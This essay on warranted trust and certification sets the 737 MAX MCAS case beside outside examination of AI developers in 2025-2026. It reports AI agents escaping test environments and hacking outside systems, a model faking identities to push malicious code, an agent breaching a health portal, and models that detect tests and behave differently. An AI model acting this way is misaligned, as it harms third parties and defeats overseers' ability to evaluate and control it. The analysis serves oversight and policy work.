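Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

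Boeing answers that it told regulators about MCAS many times, by name, and described it as new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information. According to the joint review, the FAA could receive it and still not understand the software because Boeing had spread the details across several documents and briefed separate groups of officials. The FAA's engineers could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

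### A late change

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, it would reach the old limit and the new one after

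$$\frac{0.6}{0.27} \approx 2.2 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2.5}{0.27} \approx 9.3 \text{ seconds}$$

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. The original version of MCAS would have stopped moving the stabiliser on its own by then. The new version would have moved it only about 1.1 degrees by then and would have continued if the pilots had not responded, so the assumption now mattered much more.

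Boeing's safety analysis covered Revision C of the software's requirements, which dealt only with high speeds. Boeing did not update the analysis when Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it decided that the analysis needed no update. It had also concluded that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it expected the pilots to correct the stabiliser after each.

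The people who decided what pilots should know did not hear about the change either. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the redesign. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and told an FAA official that the system operated only far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

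| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Boeing's engineers | In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot who took over ten seconds to respond called the result "catastrophic" | How airline pilots would react with many alarms sounding |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | That MCAS was changing | That it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the simulator test had gone |
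| FAA engineers | That MCAS existed | Its inputs and limits in any detail |
| FAA officials who set pilot training | Boeing's description of a system that rarely operated | How much more it could do after the redesign |
| Most airline pilots | That the FAA had certified the aircraft | That MCAS existed |

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. The following June, another engineer wrongly told colleagues that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty. Six internal documents repeated the result of the simulator test between 2015 and 2018, and at least four employees authorised to act for the FAA had worked on or received them. Boeing could find no record of sending any of these documents to the FAA, and no rule required it to send them.

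Responsibility for assuring safety was divided, and nobody combined the evidence. The chief project engineer, whose job came closest to doing so, approved MCAS without knowing the facts that made it dangerous.

### What the pilots trusted

Before the Lion Air crash, most pilots had no information about the performance, process or purpose of MCAS. It seldom operated in normal flight, so they could not learn about it by watching, and the manual did not mention it. They trusted the aircraft because it was a 737 and the FAA had certified it, but strictly speaking they neither trusted nor distrusted MCAS itself. Their trust in the aircraft was based on its category, which is the analogical route in Lee and See's model. It had little temporal specificity because the pilots had no indication that this 737 might behave differently from earlier ones.

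The redesign was also close to a real-life version of Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Boeing made MCAS more powerful, which made it more dangerous if its sensor failed. The safety analysis stayed the same, the FAA certified the aircraft, and nobody told the pilots about the change. Nobody measured the pilots' trust either, but they had no new information that could have lowered it. Their trust in this part of the aircraft was therefore unwarranted, although each pilot had a sensible reason for it.

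### What pilots needed to know

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission by saying that training material should teach pilots how to fly the aircraft, not the details of its systems. This is right as a general principle, because pilots cannot study every component and would gain little from knowing how often a sensor fails. But Boeing's safety analysis treated the pilots as the main protection against a false activation of MCAS. If a safety analysis relies on pilots to stop a fault, they must have the knowledge it assumes.

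Pilots needed to know that software could move the stabiliser repeatedly without their command, and that a false angle reading could trigger both this movement and several unrelated alarms. They also needed to know to return the stabiliser to a balanced position with the electric controls before using the cutout switches. After that, they have to turn a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft gets faster and further out of balance. The pilots' training did not specifically cover this.

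Only the certifiers needed to know why MCAS depended on one sensor, how likely that sensor was to fail, and which revision of MCAS the safety analysis described. They could have used this information to demand a second sensor or a lower limit, but a pilot could not have used it during a dive.

The Lion Air flight on 28 October supports this division. Its crew saved the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed, because a spare pilot in the cockpit knew the right action. Most flights do not have a spare pilot. Boeing sent airlines a message explaining MCAS on 10 November 2018, but the Ethiopian Airlines flight still crashed four months later, which suggests that a written warning was not enough.

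The certifiers also misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, but the guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The joint review found no studies supporting these figures, and a NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In this case the engineers' trust in the operators was badly calibrated, and the aircraft's design relied on it.

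### Aviation's safety record

Airliners rarely crash, and this is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the case. In October 2019, after both MAX accidents, the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The US record ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but that collision was not caused by a fault like the one in MCAS.

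Airline passengers know almost nothing about how an aircraft works or who approved it, yet their trust in flying is usually well placed. This supports Knowles and Richards's claim that the public can depend on institutions without understanding the technology. It is weaker evidence for the value of certification itself, because trained pilots, maintenance crews, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also keep crashes rare, and pilots sometimes save aircraft that certifiers should not have approved.

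The average also reveals little about a new aircraft. Suppose that a new type is five times as dangerous as the average, with one fatal crash in every 500,000 flights. The probability that it completes its first 500,000 flights without one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500{,}000}\right)^{500{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

so a dangerous type could easily fly for a long time with a perfect record. Until a new type has flown a great deal, people have to rely on its certification, and the MAX crashed while it was still in that period.

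Aviation's institutions corrected the mistake only after the second crash. The FAA reviewed MCAS after the Lion Air accident, and a draft report noted gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but identified no breach of the rules. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, so it helped to have several regulators that could act independently. The reviewers concluded more broadly that an aircraft with complex, interacting systems can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

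### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and the act prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work.

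The duty to disclose would have covered MCAS whether Boeing called it new or an addition to Speed Trim. The rule about pilots' behaviour directly addresses the four-second assumption. But disclosure helps only if someone at the FAA has the time and expertise to understand the information. An office with two technical staff for each Boeing programme would still have struggled to do that. The joint review had therefore asked the FAA to check whether the office had enough experienced engineers.

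Despite the rule against interference, delegated employees could still face retaliation. In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them. Boeing also changed MCAS on the MAX to use both sensors. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how a board of independent safety and flight-test experts evaluated the new design.

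### How far the case applies to learned systems

Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS rather than using machine learning, and anyone with the full set of documents could have worked out what it would do with a false reading. It failed because nobody responsible for approving it had brought those documents together. The case shows that an experienced regulator with strong legal powers can certify a dangerous system, even one simple enough to understand.

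The 737 MAX case does not show how often delegated certification leaves such gaps. The two crashes involved the same design, so they count as one case, and investigators examined its certification closely only because the aircraft crashed. Similar gaps that have not yet caused an accident might be common in other delegated certifications, or they might be rare. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. That is an informed judgement, but nobody has tested it by comparing aircraft certified with more and less delegation.

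Learned systems share some of these conditions, including late changes, scattered evidence and safety plans that rely on a person to notice mistakes. They are harder to certify, because a certifier cannot tell from a learned model's documents how it will respond to every false input. But assumptions about the person are as easy to test as they were for the MAX. A hospital that expects doctors to catch a learned system's errors can give ordinary doctors a normal workload, include some wrong answers without saying which, and count how many the doctors catch.

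## Outside examination of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX. Most outside examiners of the most capable AI systems have no comparable power, and they see a system only because its developer agreed to show it. Companies and governments have also announced some examinations that have not started. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

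| Examiner | Basis | Promised or planned | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies will hire them by 31 December | Companies signed in September and agreed dates in December |
| European Commission | Binding law | Formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to press reports | Questions to both companies, according to press reports |
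| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Possibly a law on testing, though ministers have not committed to one | Research on more than 30 systems, with some tests before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary | Tests under new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | More than 40 evaluations, some before release |

### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works.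 An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that laws may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

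The companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

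The dates are also in an odd order, with the auditors due a month before the standards they will presumably apply. The companies seem to be setting those standards themselves. The board committees may hold their first reviews before the auditors have any findings. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, since a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give Americans and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026). *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But the auditors will report to the board, and the dated commitments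 do not include publishing their findings. If a company publishes nothing more, the public will know that it has an auditor, but not how strict the auditor is or whether the company, which chooses the auditor, took its advice.

### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

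The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Neither company has been formally accused of anything.

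Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Such an exemption makes sense because a developer should be able to study a dangerous model before selling it. But that reason is weaker when a test affects outsiders, who suffer the same harm whether the agent that hacked them was a product or an experiment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could examine a model on the market but not the tests that concerned it.

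### Testing before release in Britain and America

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, has access to some models before their public release but is not a regulator. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute did not intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe. It also said that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests and would publish only selected results. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published since then, summarizes trends from its research on more than 30 systems.

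In July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute their recent core models before release. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft and xAI have agreed to submit models to both the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

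Government testers can have better access than any customer. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers give the American centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that it can find out what a model could do if someone got round them. Time may limit testers more than access does. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an American scheme under which companies can submit models up to 30 days before release. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case took three months to review a single argument.

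The British institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026, when agents took actions the testers had not sanctioned in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 researched the people who maintain a real open-source program, created false identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. That rate does not apply to ordinary use, where safeguards are on.

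The institute published a report on this failure on 4 August, a week after the last of the runs. On 23 October, it published a further investigation and Anthropic published its own, so readers could compare the two accounts. No law seems to have required these publications, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access might find it harder to be as frank about a failure that was entirely the developer's.

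### Information that arrives late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

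Both judgements are reasonable. The harm may have been small, but for about three months the government could not check the portal for itself or decide whether to warn anyone. Anyone assessing OpenAI in July using only what the Australian government knew would have missed one of the most relevant facts. An auditor certifying the company that month would have missed it too, unless the auditor had access to the company's own incident records.

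A developer may report a breach late because it has not noticed it, in which case it needs better monitoring. It may also know about the breach and keep quiet, which only a duty to report would address. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain that companies can have a reason to stay silent, because documenting a system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a competitor that says little avoids this exposure. They point out that aviation has compulsory incident reporting, whereas the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues think enforcement is still immature compared with aviation.

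Safety warnings can also stay inside a company. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, some employees knew about the danger well before any outside examiner could have.

### Disagreement about what insiders may share

Outside examiners need employees to tell them where to look, but companies have secrets they are entitled to protect. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*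 (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

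Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because that depends on what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule, and the dismissal can still make colleagues more careful about what they tell an examiner, whatever the company's motives. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had limited freedom to talk to the agency, and important facts about MCAS stayed inside the company.

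METR reported later in October that outsiders had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

A company and its examiner could prevent some disputes by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, what employees may tell the examiner and who decides in doubtful cases. Employees would then know what they could discuss, and if the examiner published the agreement, readers of its report would know which subjects the company had excluded.

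### Models that suspect a test

A test result warrants trust only if the test resembles the system's use, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

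The figure is striking, but it does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless. A model may raise the possibility and then behave exactly as it would have done anyway. The examiner needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the examiner will see it misbehave in

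$$0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.10 \approx 1.4\%$$

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of cases in real use, the rate there will be

$$0.10 \times 0.01 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 9.1\%$$

or nearly seven times as high. A model that behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test would show no such difference, even if it suspected one every time.

Developers do not always publish enough for outsiders to judge how awareness of being tested affects a model's results. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs inside the model that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because without the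 direction a reader cannot tell whether the published results make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

After the July incident, the institute found signs that a model may behave worse when it suspects a test, whereas people usually worry that it will behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original exercise. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were only part of a simulation. In the original exercise, the people were real. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

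Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that excuses an attack by mistakenly believing that no real people are involved could make the same mistake when deployed. They found similar results in models from other developers, so the problem is not limited to one company. Testing alone is unlikely to solve it, and examiners will also need records of what models do in real use.

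### The case for independent certification

The Commission and the two government testing bodies look mainly for dangers, and little of what they find helps a hospital choose between two systems. In a paper the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues call for independent certification to fill this gap. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which produces good results that outsiders can verify. They argue that companies have worked on responsible AI for a decade without giving buyers any way to recognise trustworthy AI.

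They explain the consequences with George Akerlof's theory of the "market for lemons". Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a good diagnostic system and $40,000 for a poor one. If half the systems on sale are good and the hospital cannot tell which, it will offer about $70,000. A developer whose good system costs $80,000 a year to provide will leave the market or cut its spending on safety. Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

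Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the Swiss Digital Trust Label. Seven scored "strong" on measurement, but none did on impact, because no scheme requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A system could satisfy the EU's rules, NIST's framework and the main international standard for managing AI without measurably benefiting its users. Six schemes gave buyers no signal, and only the Digital Trust Label scored "strong" on this criterion. Such a label can raise people's trust in a system without indicating how accurate it is. The people most affected by AI had little say in nearly all the schemes.

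The comparison is a useful overview, but its individual scores are not solid enough to rely on. The researchers chose the schemes for variety and say they scored eight qualities, although their table shows seven. It is also a little unfair to fault a test of model safety for not being a consumer label. Their main finding does not depend on the exact scores, since anyone can check whether a scheme calls for evidence of benefit.

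Their proposed certificate would cover a system in use, including the people and procedures around it, and assessment would continue after release. A body independent of the AI industry would award it at several levels, as the LEED scheme does for green buildings. A safe system with little evidence of benefit could earn the lowest level, and its developer would know what evidence the next level required. The researchers expect buyers to drive adoption. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data, which became practically compulsory when large customers began to demand it from suppliers.

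They answer the objection that companies lack the means to measure all this by pointing out that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. This is a good answer for the lowest level but a much weaker one for the higher levels, because the researchers say that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist. Much of the existing evidence also comes from tests before release, which they say models can increasingly recognise. The Medicare breach also suggests that a certifier would need some way to learn of incidents that a developer had not reported.

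Another objection is that law has more authority than a voluntary certificate. The researchers agree, and propose that regulation set the minimum, technical standards define it in detail, and certifiers check systems against the standards. They argue against waiting for legislation because it often arrives after a product is in wide use. Connecticut has begun to combine law and certification. A law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet the state's objectives for safety and governance.

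Papakonstantinou and colleagues think the most practical objection is that buyers may not care, since many choose by price, convenience or brand. They therefore propose building certification into purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. This could work for hospitals and government departments, which have purchasing rules and can be held to them. It helps less when the buyer and the person at risk want different things, as a bank and its loan applicants may. The researchers want affected communities to help define what counts as a benefit, but a developer will seek a certificate based on the applicants' definition only if the bank or the law requires one.
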